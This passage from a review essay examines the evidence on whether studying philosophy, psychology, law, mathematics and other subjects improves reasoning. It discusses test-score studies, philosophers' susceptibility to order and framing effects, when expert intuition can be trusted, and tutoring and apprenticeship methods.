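Prinzing and Vazquez got similar results with a second method. They estimated each student's probability of choosing philosophy from SAT scores, family income, parents' education, politics, religion and other traits, and gave more weight to students in other majors who resembled philosophy majors. Alejandro Farieta and Marcos Delprato used a related method on trainee teachers in Colombia and found evidence that studying philosophy improved scores on a test of analysing arguments in texts.

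### How much of the difference philosophy causes

The lack of any difference on GRE Quantitative is some evidence for a real effect. If philosophy majors had simply become more hardworking or better at taking tests than their classmates, their maths scores should have risen too. But this doesn't rule out other causes that affect only verbal skills. Someone who chooses philosophy at eighteen may have read difficult books for the next four years anyway, and improved more than others with the same SAT score.

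The SAT also has no section on logical reasoning, as Prinzing and Vazquez acknowledge. Among first-year students with identical SAT scores, those who already reason better and enjoy logic puzzles may be more likely to choose philosophy. If so, the comparison would mistake an ability they had at eighteen for an effect of the degree. A head start of about 0.2 standard deviations would account for the whole LSAT difference if it lasted through college, and the first-week results make one of that size quite plausible. Giving students the same reasoning test at both ends of college, as Prinzing and Vazquez recommend, would deal with this problem.

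The GRE Verbal result is less open to this objection, because the SAT's verbal part tests similar skills. But random error in SAT scores makes the slope *b* too small, so the adjustment removes too little. In the example above, if a fifth of the variation in each group's SAT scores is noise, the correct slope is 0.7/0.8, about 0.88. The head start then predicts 44 points instead of 35, which leaves 26 to attribute to the degree. This noise could account for some of the difference but probably not most of it.

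Students also reported the scores themselves. Chris Surprenant, a philosopher who has surveyed many students, says in the comments on Daily Nous' *How to Show that Studying Philosophy Improves Thinking Skills* that they often exaggerate their grades. He adds that this matters only if philosophy majors exaggerate more than others, and he sees no reason to think they do. Differences in effort between the two tests could be a bigger problem. If a clever teenager hardly prepares for the SAT but later works hard for the GRE, her major will appear to have caused the improvement, and philosophy may attract more such teenagers than engineering does.

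As with other questionnaires of this kind, the self-ratings may be inaccurate, and studying philosophy may make them more so. A philosophy major who says that she frequently supports her opinions with a logical argument may only be describing her coursework. She also knows that philosophers are supposed to welcome challenges to their views, which may lead her to overrate her own openness.

Only a minority of students take the GRE or LSAT, and perhaps only the best philosophy majors do. Prinzing and Vazquez reasoned that, if so, high SAT scores should predict taking these tests more strongly among philosophy majors than among others. They found no sign of this. Philosophy majors were also more likely than others to take each test, about three and a half times as likely for the LSAT, which makes it harder to believe that only the very best took them. But the SAT comparison covers only the abilities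 that the SAT measures, so it would miss a tendency for philosophy majors to take the LSAT after discovering at college that they were good at logic.

The test scores are also old, and the GRE, the LSAT and the students who take them have changed since 2004. Vazquez and Prinzing (2025) say in their summary for general readers, *Studying philosophy does make people better thinkers*, that their measures can't show whether philosophy majors use their abilities for truth and justice or for personal gain. They also disclose that a grant from the American Philosophical Association, which has an interest in the results, funded the research.

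The 2025 study solves several problems that Prinzing and Vazquez raised in 2024 in a reply to the philosopher Thomas Metcalf. Metcalf had noted that philosophy majors rank higher on tests after college than prospective philosophy majors do on tests before it. Prinzing and Vazquez objected that these are largely different people, since many students discover philosophy at college and others abandon it. The SAT's published figures also combine philosophy with theology and religious studies. The 2025 study follows the same individuals and counts philosophy separately.

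Given this evidence, "no strong evidence" is no longer accurate, but the "does" in the title is still too strong. Philosophy probably improves verbal reasoning somewhat, though by less than the headline figures, and the evidence for an effect on logical reasoning is weaker.

Prinzing and Vazquez doubt that anyone will ever run a large randomised experiment on choosing a major. David Wallace, a philosopher of physics, proposed two in the Daily Nous comments, assuming an unlimited budget. In one, a university pays students to sign up for an introductory philosophy course until there are at least twice as many students as places, then holds a lottery to decide who gets in. In the other, students who plan to major in philosophy each receive, say, $50,000 for agreeing to a coin toss, and those who get heads must never take another philosophy course. Detecting an effect of 0.3 would take about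 350 students, or $17.5 million in payments.

The lottery is much cheaper, and a university with an oversubscribed philosophy course could run it without paying anyone, but it would show the effect of one course rather than a degree. Comparing philosophy majors with students who minor in it would be cheaper still. If philosophy causes the difference, minors should fall between majors and other students, but they would also do so if they were somewhat less keen on philosophy than majors to begin with.

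### Psychology, medicine, law and chemistry

Studying students in other subjects can show whether different training improves different kinds of reasoning. Lehman and colleagues tested graduate students at the University of Michigan in their first year and again two years later. They retested 77 law students, 87 medical students, 24 psychologists and 18 chemists.

Some questions were about statistics, and others were about flawed comparisons. In one comparison question, a mayor defends an unpopular police chief by saying that crime has fallen by 12% since the chief took office, and students choose the fact that most weakens this defence. The best answer is that crime fell by 18% in the two most similar cities nearby. A third set of questions used "if" rules, like Wason's card task, and a fourth tested general verbal reasoning.

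All four groups improved slightly in verbal reasoning, by 4% to 14%. On statistics and comparisons, the psychologists improved dramatically and the medical students substantially, but the lawyers and chemists did not improve significantly. On "if" problems, the psychologists, medical students and lawyers improved, but the chemists did not. Practice on the test is unlikely to explain the gains, because separate groups of medical and law students who took it twice within about six weeks did no better the second time.

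Lehman and colleagues had expected roughly this pattern. Psychologists study statistics and learn to look for missing control groups. Medical students learn that tests give false positives and that, because people who smoke also tend to drink coffee, either habit might seem to cause an illness. Lawyers work with permissions and obligations, many of which have the form "if this, then that". Chemists, at least in their first two years, rarely have to separate several uncertain causes.

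Self-selection is less of a worry here than in a simple comparison of graduates, because the study followed the same people, and the students who stayed on in the four groups had begun with similar scores on everything except verbal reasoning. But 13 of the 31 chemists left their programme before the second test. The psychologists may also have learned a list of common flaws instead of a general habit of looking for other explanations. A student who memorised "check for a control group" will catch the mayor's mistake, but might miss a flaw that isn't on the list.

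Lehman and colleagues then compared first-year and third-year students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Psychology students there improved less, so the researchers divided them into social scientists, such as those in clinical and developmental psychology, and natural scientists, such as those studying physiology. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, adjusted for admission test scores.

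| Kind of reasoning | Social science psychologists, 1st → 3rd year | Natural science psychologists, 1st → 3rd year | Chemists, 1st → 3rd year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics and comparisons | 41 → 64 | 47 → 36 | 29 → 34 |
| "If" problems | 33 → 52 | 53 → 36 | 39 → 31 |
| Verbal | 51 → 56 | 42 → 46 | 50 → 51 |

The striking gain among social scientists is plausible, since they study everyday behaviour and the problems were everyday ones, but the researchers split the psychologists only after seeing a smaller gain than at Michigan. Without the split, psychologists went from about 43% to 54% on statistics and comparisons. The natural science groups had only eight and nine people, and it is hard to believe that two years of graduate school made them 17 points worse at "if" problems.

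Darrin Lehman and Richard Nisbett followed undergraduates in a similar study published in 1990. Social science students improved most at statistics and comparisons, while natural science and humanities students improved at "if" problems. The social science result matches the graduate study, but the natural science result fits it poorly, because graduate training in chemistry had not helped with "if" problems at all.

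### Mathematics

Universities and governments often claim that mathematics teaches people to think logically in general. For *Does mathematics training lead to better logical thinking and reasoning?*, Cresswell and Speelman (2020) gave a set of well-known reasoning problems to students and academics at an Australian university. They ranged from first-years with weak school results in maths to research mathematicians. In one problem, a married man is looking at Anne, who is looking at an unmarried man. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at an unmarried man, and if she isn't, a married man is looking at her. Most people think it is impossible to tell without knowing whether Anne is married.

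In general, people with more mathematical training solved more problems, until scores approached the maximum. Training plausibly helps, because splitting a problem into cases, as the Anne puzzle requires, is a standard method of proof. But the groups also differed in talent and interest, and each person took the test only once, so the trend is weak evidence that training caused the higher scores.

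Matthew Inglis, Adrian Simpson and colleagues ran more informative studies, which Cresswell and Speelman summarise. On Wason's card task, only 13% of first-year mathematics students at a leading British university got the right answer, compared with 4% of arts students. This was a comparison between groups, but other studies followed students for up to two years and took account of their intelligence and thinking habits before the training.

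These follow-up studies used simple arguments with "if". Suppose that if the museum is open, its flag is up. If the flag is up, it doesn't follow that the museum is open, and if the museum is closed, it doesn't follow that the flag is down. Mathematics students got better at rejecting these invalid inferences. If the flag is down, it does follow that the museum is closed. But the mathematics students in England became less likely to accept this valid argument. Perhaps mathematics made them warier of every inference except the most direct.

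Mathematics did not seem to make students more reflective either. Nina Attridge and Inglis gave the Cognitive Reflection Test to sixteen-year-olds studying mathematics or English literature, repeated it a year later, and found no difference between the groups.

### Whether each subject improves the inferences it uses

Most of these results fit the idea that students get better at the inferences they practise in their subject. Psychology students improve at spotting bad comparisons, law students at applying rules, and philosophy majors at verbal tests but not at mathematics. The improvements extend to everyday topics, which is more transfer than one would expect from McPeck's view, but each subject seems to help with only some kinds of reasoning.

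The idea is less useful if researchers wait until they have seen the results to decide which inferences a subject uses. Philosophy is a good test, because many philosophers study formal logic and nearly all of them use "if" constantly. Yet Nisbett reports that two years of graduate training in philosophy did not improve reasoning about "if". The earlier experiments on teaching logic suggest that this is because philosophers learn "if" as a formal rule, while lawyers apply it to permissions and obligations. If so, using an inference often is not enough to get better at it.

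According to Nisbett, the same study of philosophers, published with Michael Morris in 1992, found that students improved on some syllogisms (arguments such as "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C") and at coming up with damaging counterarguments to a claim. Students had to produce these counterarguments themselves. The LSAT's multiple-choice questions don't require this, so even the largest study of philosophy majors did not measure the skill.

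## How trained and expert reasoners handle problems without agreed answers

Many of the questions people argue about are ill-structured, meaning they have no agreed method of solution and no agreed test of the answer. One example is whether limiting a city's growth would protect farmland without reducing employment. Researchers can't mark the answers right or wrong, so they look at how people defend them, or at whether the answers change for reasons that shouldn't matter. People trained in philosophy do very well on the first measure, but no better than other academics on the second.

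### Seven stages of justifying a belief

King and Kitchener (2004), in *Reflective Judgment*, describe a model of how adults come to think about ill-structured problems. They measure this thinking with an interview of about an hour on four disputes: how the Egyptian pyramids were built, how human beings came to exist, whether chemical additives in food are safe, and whether news reporting is accurate. The interviewer asks what people believe and why, how sure they are, whether those who disagree are wrong, and how experts can disagree. Trained raters then match the answers to the model's seven stages.

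| Group | Stage | View of knowledge | How people justify a belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prereflective | 1 | People know what they see | They see no need to |
| | 2 | Certain, though perhaps not yet available | An authority holds it |
| | 3 | Certain, or uncertain for the time being | Authority where an answer exists, personal opinion elsewhere |
| Quasi-reflective | 4 | Always partly uncertain | Reasons and evidence, often chosen to fit the belief |
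| | 5 | Dependent on a person's perspective | The rules of a particular field or context |
| Reflective | 6 | A conclusion built from several sources | Comparing evidence and opinion across perspectives |
| | 7 | The most reasonable result of inquiry so far | Weight of evidence, explanatory value and the risk of error |

Asked whether the Egyptians built the pyramids, someone at Stage 2 might say yes, because a history teacher said so. A Stage 4 interviewee thought we would never know, since nobody who was there is left to ask. A Stage 7 interviewee placed the Egyptian theory "very far along the continuum of what is probable". The people at Stages 2 and 7 agree about who built the pyramids, but only the one at Stage 7 treats the answer as a conclusion that new evidence could overturn.

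In 25 American studies with more than 1,500 people, average scores rose from 3.2 in high school to 3.6 in the first year of college, 4.0 in the last year, 4.6 in early graduate study and 5.3 in advanced doctoral study. King and Kitchener say that only the advanced doctoral students consistently reasoned at the reflective level. Even this seems to overstate the students' reasoning, because their average of 5.3 is well short of Stage 6, where the reflective level begins.

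These averages compare different people, so they could rise just because more reflective students stay in education. King and Kitchener therefore followed 80 people for ten years. Average scores rose from 2.77 to 5.29 among the high school pupils, from 3.76 to 5.05 among the college students and from 5.67 to 6.21 among the doctoral students. Individuals do move up, then, mostly in the order the model predicts, but the study doesn't show that education is the cause. All but one of the high school pupils still in the study at the end had finished a degree, which left almost nobody without college to compare them with. A third of the original 80 had also dropped out.

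Critics of stage models object that people don't reason at one stage at a time, and that a sequence found in one culture may not hold in others. King and Kitchener accept both points. They don't claim their sequence is universal, and their raters can record up to three stages for a single problem. In the ten-year study, nearly everyone drew on more than one stage. King and Kitchener now describe development as overlapping waves, in which people use higher stages more and lower ones less.

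Scores also depend on how much help people get. Students score about one stage higher when they rank ready-made statements than when they answer open questions. So someone who scores at Stage 4 in an interview may recognise a better answer without being able to produce it.

The interview measures what people assume about evidence, not how well they weigh it, which is a bigger limitation for anyone who wants to train good judgement. Someone could talk sensibly about degrees of certainty and still be badly wrong about the pyramids. The assumptions seem fairly general, since people's most common stage was the same across problems 75% of the time, but scores on any two problems correlated at only about .45.

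### Producing evidence and counterarguments

For her 1991 book *The Skills of Argument*, the psychologist Deanna Kuhn interviewed 160 people aged 14 to 69 about why released prisoners return to crime, why children fail at school and what causes unemployment. She asked them for a theory and the evidence for it, then for what an opponent might say, what could prove the theory wrong, and how to answer the opponent (Baron, 1992, *The Skills of Argument by Deanna Kuhn*).

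About half the answers succeeded. People who had been to college, or were heading there, did better by roughly 25 percentage points, while age and sex made almost no difference. A common failure was to offer a story as evidence. For example, someone who blames unemployment for reoffending might describe a man who leaves prison, can't find a job and starts stealing. This story illustrates the theory but doesn't support it. A lower rate of reoffending among ex-prisoners who found work would be evidence. Most people thought their evidence proved their theory, and their confidence was unrelated to the quality of that evidence.

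Baron thinks Kuhn was sometimes too strict, because a plausible mechanism can be real evidence. For example, the claim that electromagnetic fields cause cancer is more credible if living tissue contains particles that respond to magnets. Some of the stories may therefore have deserved partial credit, though that probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the groups.

Kuhn also interviewed five parole officers, five teachers and five graduate students in philosophy. In her chapter *The role of expertise* (1991), she asks whether long experience of a topic improves reasoning about it. People in the main sample reasoned slightly better about topics they had some personal experience of. But Baron reports that the parole officers' and teachers' familiarity with their subjects had no effect on their reasoning, and that the philosophy students succeeded on every question.

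At the end, Kuhn showed people two pieces of useless evidence. One was a story about a single prisoner or pupil that mentioned no causes, and the other was a study of 25 cases with no control group, in which experts found support for three different causes. Most people took this evidence to support their own theory, and the philosophers were the only group who all said it was useless. Baron wonders what the philosophers would have said about useful evidence. This matters because someone who rejects all evidence would also have passed.

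These results fit badly with McPeck's view that good thinking depends on knowledge of the subject. Knowing a lot about prisoners did not help people argue about them, and training in an unrelated subject apparently did. But five philosophers is a tiny sample, and they may have argued this well before they studied philosophy. Kuhn also asked the questions that come up every week in philosophy seminars, so the philosophers were used to the task even though the topics were new to them.

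### A problem from someone else's field

James Voss and colleagues tested in 1983 whether experts keep their advantage on another field's problem. They asked people to imagine running the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture after several years of poor harvests, and to say how they would raise production. Schunn and Anderson, in *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, summarise how four groups approached it:

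| Group | Analysing the problem first | Solutions | Supporting arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political scientists who studied the Soviet Union | A lot | Few, abstract | Long chains |
| Political scientists who studied other regions | A lot | Few, abstract | Short |
| Chemists | Little | Many, concrete | Short |
| Undergraduates on a course about Soviet policy | Little | Many, concrete | Short |

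A chemist or undergraduate might start listing remedies, such as fertiliser, tractors and better roads. A political scientist might first ask why earlier ministers had failed, conclude that farmers gained nothing from a bigger harvest, and propose one change to the farmers' incentives. A specialist on Latin America would also think to do this, but only the Soviet specialist would know enough to trace the proposal through the bureaucracy.

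The chemists reasoned about farming policy no differently from undergraduates, despite their scientific training. Schunn and Anderson point out that the chemists may have had the right skills but lacked the knowledge to use them. The comparison also covers only how people reasoned, so it doesn't show whose plan would have produced more wheat.

In *How experts solve a novel problem in experimental design*, Jan Maarten Schraagen found a similar split within psychology. He asked people to design a study of what drinkers taste in Coca-Cola and its rivals. According to Schunn and Anderson, psychologists from other specialities worked as systematically as experts on taste, and much more systematically than students. But other experts on taste rated their fellow specialists' designs much higher than the outsiders', which were logical but unlikely to work for practical reasons.

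Schunn and Anderson gave a problem about memory to four memory researchers, six psychologists from other specialities and 30 undergraduates. All of them designed simulated experiments and saw the results. Schunn and Anderson concluded that psychologists share many general skills of experimentation, and that bright undergraduates lack many of them. In both studies, the shared skills extended only to neighbouring branches of psychology, so neither study contradicts the result for the chemists.

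The chemists' failure seems to conflict with the success of Kuhn's philosophers. One likely reason for the difference is that Kuhn's topics required only everyday knowledge, and she used questions to prompt people for what to produce next. Voss's problem required knowledge of the Soviet Union, and people had to decide for themselves to analyse it before proposing anything. Giving philosophers the Soviet problem would show whether they still reason well without those two kinds of help.

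### Philosophers' verdicts on moral cases

Philosophers often test a principle against an imagined case and treat their intuitive verdict as evidence. In the best-known example, the trolley problem, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In the Switch version, you can flip a switch to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the Push version, you can stop it only by pushing someone with a heavy backpack in front of it. Many people would flip the switch but not push. The doctrine of double effect would justify this difference, since it holds that using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect.

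Ordinary people's verdicts on such cases change with irrelevant details, which makes them doubtful evidence. According to the expertise defence, philosophers' training protects them from this problem. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) point out that this defence works only if philosophers' verdicts are both different from other people's and better. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* explains that supporters of the defence put the burden of proof on its critics, so the critics began testing philosophers.

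Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, gave moral cases in varying order to philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. The order affected all three groups' verdicts by similar amounts. It also seemed to affect which principles philosophers endorsed. About 62% of philosophers who saw the trolley case Switch before Push endorsed the doctrine of the double effect, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first.

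*Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015) tested the defence under conditions more favourable to it. In the study, 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects rated two trolley cases from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). The researchers told a randomly chosen half to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. This group took about twice as long as the rest.

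Among all respondents, the average rating for flipping the switch was 3.2 when that case came first and 4.2 when it came second, an effect size of 0.62. When Switch came first, 24% gave Push and Switch the same rating, compared with 45% when Push came first. Philosophers were not significantly less affected by the order than other academics. The instruction to reflect did not reduce the effect, nor did familiarity with the trolley problem, a stable opinion about it or claimed expertise on it. Professors who specialised in ethics gave the two cases the same rating 26% of the time in one order and 56% in the other, though some of them saw a trapdoor version instead of Push.

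The study also tested framing, the effect of describing the same facts differently. In one problem, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one in four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. The first programme can equally be described as one in which 600 people die for certain. 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the description was about deaths, and 32% did when it was about lives saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%.

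Some people may read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which would give the two descriptions different meanings. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts should know the intended meaning, and that the wording influenced people's second answers less, even though they could have misread the second question in the same way. Misreading therefore probably doesn't explain most of the effect.

The results are strong evidence that training does not protect philosophers' quick verdicts on these cases, but weaker evidence about published philosophy. The effect of order on support for the doctrine of the double effect did not replicate: 59% of philosophers endorsed it after seeing Switch first, and 62% after the reverse order. The median time on the first trolley case was only 98 seconds, even for people asked to reflect. A philosopher writing a paper can go back to the first case after thinking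 about the second, and will probably hear from colleagues who disagree.

Other studies mostly count against the expertise defence too. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich found that philosophers' verdicts depended on whether a case was about themselves or someone else. The effect was about as large as for non-philosophers, but in the opposite direction. *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (Schulz, Cokely and Feltz, 2011) found that experts' judgements about free will varied with personality. According to Daily Nous, further research has confirmed the order effects. Philosophers do score well on the Cognitive Reflection Test and in Kuhn's interviews, which defenders can cite, but being good at checking a tempting answer or producing a counterargument does not make someone's moral verdicts reliable.

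### When to trust an expert's intuition

Philosophers are not unusual in being skilled at one task and unreliable at another that looks similar. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, and Gary Klein spent much of his studying firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions were good. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, agree that an intuition deserves trust only if two conditions hold:

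- The environment is regular enough to provide reliable cues.
- The person has had the chance to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

Some nurses who care for newborn babies could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though at first they couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about particular babies and identified the cues they were using, including some that were new to the medical literature. The nurses had the chance to learn these cues because they had seen many sick babies and soon found out which ones were infected.

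Stock pickers fail the first condition, because a share's price already reflects any public information that would predict its value. Long-range political forecasters fail it too, although forecasters of nearer events at least get a score they can learn from. Feedback can also be misleading. An early twentieth-century doctor was often right when he predicted which patients on his ward would develop typhoid, but he was infecting them himself by examining their tongues without washing his hands in between.

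Kahneman and Klein cite a review by the psychologist James Shanteau that found real expertise among chess masters, livestock judges, test pilots and mathematicians, but poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Some professions appeared on both lists. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts but much worse at noticing signs of fraud.

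Experts can't rely on confidence to tell these tasks apart. People tend to feel sure when their information hangs together, even if it is poor. This is a particular problem in philosophy, where people work hard to make their theories consistent.

### Which philosophical skills get feedback

Kahneman and Klein do not discuss philosophy, and their two conditions give different answers for different parts of it.

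| Task | Reliable cues | Quick, clear feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting an invalid step | Yes, in the form of the argument | Yes, from a counterexample |
| Noticing that a word has changed its meaning | Usually | Usually, by rewriting the argument with one meaning throughout |
| Predicting colleagues' objections | Yes | Yes, but only about what colleagues think |
| Judging whether a premise is plausible | Sometimes | Rarely |
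| Judging a whole position | Unclear | Almost never |

Suppose a student argues that if every event has a prior cause, then nobody could have acted differently, and that since nobody could have acted differently, every event has a prior cause. A tutor can reply that if Rex is a dog, then Rex is an animal, but being an animal doesn't make Rex a dog. The student learns within a minute that the inference is invalid, and can practise on fifty more arguments that week. Intuitions about validity should therefore improve with training, at least if it includes many such exercises.

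Suppose a student concludes that free will is compatible with every event having a prior cause. No later event will show whether this is right. Approval from supervisors, referees and friends may show only that the student has learned to think as they do. A supervisor who teaches a view and then takes the student's agreement as a sign of good judgement is relying on evidence that the teaching itself may have produced. Agreement among experts is better evidence if they reached their views independently, which people who trained in the same department have not fully done.

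The two conditions apply to intuition, but philosophers can also break a position into steps and check each one, which gives them an advantage over the stock picker. The risk of a mistake still grows with the number of steps. If an argument needs ten steps and a philosopher is 95% reliable on each, the chance of judging all ten correctly is only about 60%, assuming the errors are independent. Some of those steps will also be premises that nobody knows how to check, and skill at spotting invalid inferences gives a philosopher no special reason to be confident about those premises.

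The framing results show that being able to check a judgement is not enough to prevent error either. Anyone can subtract 200 from 800 and see that the two descriptions of the first programme are equivalent. About 62% of the philosophers said they already knew about framing effects, but they were not detectably less affected than the others.

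## Teaching reasoning by apprenticeship and one-to-one tuition

If experts can't fully explain how they judge an argument, students may learn more by working beside an expert, through apprenticeship or individual tuition, than by studying a list of rules. Tutoring raises schoolchildren's test scores, though by much less than its best-known advocate claimed, and young researchers seem to do better around able senior colleagues. But nearly all the school trials concern questions with known answers. In the studies of researchers, it is hard to separate what mentors taught from which students they attracted and how they helped those students' careers.

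### Skills that people cannot fully explain

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, called this kind of knowledge tacit, meaning that people can use it but can't fully state it as rules. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) gives the example of a cyclist who keeps her balance without knowing how, or while believing a wrong theory of how. He thought medical diagnosis was similar. A textbook can list the symptoms of a disease, but students have to practise recognising them at the bedside with a teacher.

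Polanyi argues that a pupil who is taught a skill through instructions still has to work out how to carry them out, and so discovers something the teacher could not tell her. For example, a philosophy teacher can tell a student to answer the strongest version of an opponent's view, but the student has to judge which version is strongest, and when she has improved the view so much that her opponent no longer holds it. Another rule might help, but she would need judgement to apply that too.

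Polanyi thought rules could guide people in an art, but only if they combined them with practical knowledge of it. He calls such rules maxims in a passage from *Personal Knowledge* (1958), quoted in brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts* (2020). He also accepted that close study can identify some elements of a skill, and that this may help in training. Researchers did this with the nurses who could spot infected newborn babies. Skills can therefore be more or less tacit, and may become less so.

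In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi goes further and argues that nobody can reach a scientific discovery by explicit inference alone. He points out that scientists often succeed by contradicting widely accepted rules. He may be right, but his examples make tacit skill look easier to recognise than it is in philosophy. A cyclist who lacks the skill falls off, whereas a philosopher who says he can just see that an argument fails may have a tacit skill or no skill at all, and his inability to explain why it fails is not evidence either way.

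### The six methods of cognitive apprenticeship

In *Cognitive Apprenticeship* (1986, published as a book chapter in 1989), Collins, Brown and Newman proposed adapting craft apprenticeship to the teaching of reading, writing and mathematics. They drew on the anthropologist Jean Lave's account of a tailoring shop in West Africa, where apprentices watch the master, then do parts of the work with his help, and gradually do more alone. Apprentices sew garments from ready-cut pieces before they learn to cut cloth, so they know early on how the parts fit together.

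Thinking is harder to learn by apprenticeship because nobody can see it. A student who reads a finished philosophy paper doesn't see the objections that the philosopher tried and dropped. Collins and colleagues therefore wanted teachers and students to make their thinking visible, for instance by talking through a problem as they work on it. They also wanted teachers to choose tasks for their educational value, whereas workshop apprentices have to practise on whatever customers order.

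Their approach has six methods. Suppose a philosophy student has written this argument:

> Maya's flatmate read her diary. Maya never found out, so it did her no harm. Therefore the flatmate did nothing wrong.

1. *Modelling.* The supervisor thinks aloud about a similar argument, that a drunk driver who got home without hitting anyone did nothing wrong. She notices that it moves from "no harm" to "not wrong", so it must assume that harmless acts are never wrong. She then rejects that assumption, because the driver was wrong to put other people at risk. She also mentions an idea that led nowhere, that the driver might have damaged his car.
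2. *Coaching.* The student tries the diary argument while the supervisor watches. He objects that Maya might find out one day. The supervisor replies that this changes the story, and asks what follows if she never does.
3. *Scaffolding.* The student is stuck, so the supervisor does part of the task for him. She writes down "Maya was not harmed" and "The flatmate did nothing wrong", and asks what would get him from one to the other. He writes "Harmless acts are never wrong." With the next argument she only reminds him to look for a gap, and with the one after that she says nothing. Collins and colleagues call this withdrawal of help fading.
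4. *Articulation.* The supervisor asks what would make a good counterexample to the missing premise. The student says that it has to be clearly harmless and clearly wrong. He realises that the drunk driver is a weak example, because some people count risk as a harm. He suggests a man who promises his dying brother to scatter his ashes at sea, then puts them in the bin.
5. *Reflection.* They compare a recording of his first attempt with how she handled the drunk driver. He sees that he questioned the facts of the story straight away, while she first looked for what the argument assumed.
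6. *Exploration.* The student chooses a question of his own, such as whether it would be wrong to read Maya's diary after her death, and works on it alone.

His revised argument might be that reading the diary was wrong even if it did no harm, because Maya was entitled to decide who read it. A student who has just seen his supervisor demonstrate a gap in his first version may well also trust her view that people have this entitlement, which she can't demonstrate in the same way.

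Collins and colleagues support their approach with successful examples from each of the three school subjects. In the reading example, reciprocal teaching, pupils and the teacher take turns leading a small group. The leader asks a question about a paragraph, summarises it, clears up anything difficult and predicts what will come next. AFT's *Cognitive Apprenticeship*, a later version for American teachers, reports that poor readers' scores on comprehension tests rose from 15% to 85% after about twenty individual sessions, and were still at 60% six months later. In groups of four to seven, scores rose from about 40% to 80%.

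These gains are very large, but they measure only the change in pupils' scores from before the teaching to after it, and answering questions about a passage is close to what the pupils had practised. The passage also determines which answers are right. Reciprocal teaching combines modelling, coaching and scaffolding, so the figures can't show how much each contributed.

### Bloom's two standard deviations

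In his 1984 essay "The 2 Sigma Problem", the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom claimed that one-to-one tutoring raises achievement by two standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil to the 98th percentile. Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* traces the figure to the dissertations of two of Bloom's students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. Anania and Burke randomly assigned pupils in fourth, fifth and eighth grade to a tutor, to ordinary class teaching, or to "mastery learning", which was class teaching with extra quizzes and corrections. After three weeks on probability or map-making, the tutored pupils scored two standard deviations higher than those in ordinary classes.

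But the tutored pupils also got the extra quizzes and corrections, and about an hour more teaching each week. Pupils in mastery learning, who had no tutor, scored about 1.1 standard deviations above the ordinary classes. So the tutoring itself explains at most:

$$2.0 - 1.1 = 0.9$$

Some of Bloom's remaining 0.9 may also be due to the tutors' special training. The tests covered only three weeks of material that was new to everyone, which makes large effects easier to get. In a 1982 meta-analysis, Peter Cohen and colleagues found that tutoring had an average effect of 0.84 on narrow tests written by the researchers, but only 0.27 on standardised tests. If Bloom's 0.9 shrank in the same proportion on a broad test, it would be about 0.3.

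Later reviews roughly agree with this. Kurt VanLehn's 2011 review put the effect of human tutoring at 0.79 standard deviations, and computer tutors that check each step did about as well, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*. *The Impressive Effects of Tutoring on PreK-12 Learning* (Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan, 2020) pooled randomised trials with schoolchildren and found an average effect of 0.37. None of the 96 studies it reviewed found an effect of two standard deviations.

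Large programmes achieve less. *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (2024), a meta-analysis of 265 randomised trials, reports that trials resembling large American programmes and using standardised tests had effects only a third to a half as large as the overall average. Scaling down the figure of 0.37 in the same way would give an effect between 0.12 and 0.19. When four large school districts paid private companies to tutor disadvantaged pupils between 2008 and 2012, pupils got about half an hour a week on average, mostly in groups. Pupils benefited only in Chicago, where the effect was 0.06.

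### What tutors do

The trials also mostly test something simpler than what a philosophy supervisor might hope to do. VanLehn's *What Do Human Tutors Do?* reviews studies that recorded or observed tutors at work. Tutors mostly explain, prompt and correct, and they give less help as the student improves. They rarely try to find out what a student has misunderstood or use Socratic questioning, which leads students to see that their answer has an absurd consequence. Students also ask few questions. In 28 hours of typed tutoring, medical students averaged about three substantial questions an hour.

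Tutors who had worked with the same student for a long time were no more effective than tutors who rotated between students. This counts against the idea that tutoring works because the tutor knows the student well. Long acquaintance may still help in research, where a supervisor may need months to understand what a student is trying to argue.

According to VanLehn, human tutors are good at noticing when a student does something differently from how the tutor would have done it. In algebra this works because the tutor knows the correct step. Nearly all the tutoring trials concern subjects like this, where the answers are already known. A philosophy tutor can catch an invalid inference in the same way, but not a mistaken premise that nobody knows how to check.

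### Oxford and Cambridge tutorials

At Oxford and Cambridge, philosophy students write an essay most weeks and discuss it for about an hour with a tutor, alone or with one or two other students. (Cambridge calls these meetings supervisions.) This is probably the best-known way of teaching philosophy by something like apprenticeship, but there is little evidence about its effects on reasoning.

In *Variation in Students' Experiences of the 'Oxford Tutorial'*, Paul Ashwin (2005) interviewed students from a range of subjects and found four ideas of what a tutorial is for. Some students thought the tutor was there to explain what they hadn't understood. At the other extreme, students thought that they and the tutor exchanged views and both came to a new understanding. Students in the same system may therefore be getting different kinds of teaching, but interviews can't show which kind makes them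 better at judging arguments.

Exam results and later careers can't show this either. Both universities select students with excellent grades, and tutorial students also have frequent writing, long reading lists and able classmates. A student who writes an essay every week might improve just as much with written comments and no meeting. No published trial appears to have randomly varied tutor time while keeping the essays and reading the same.

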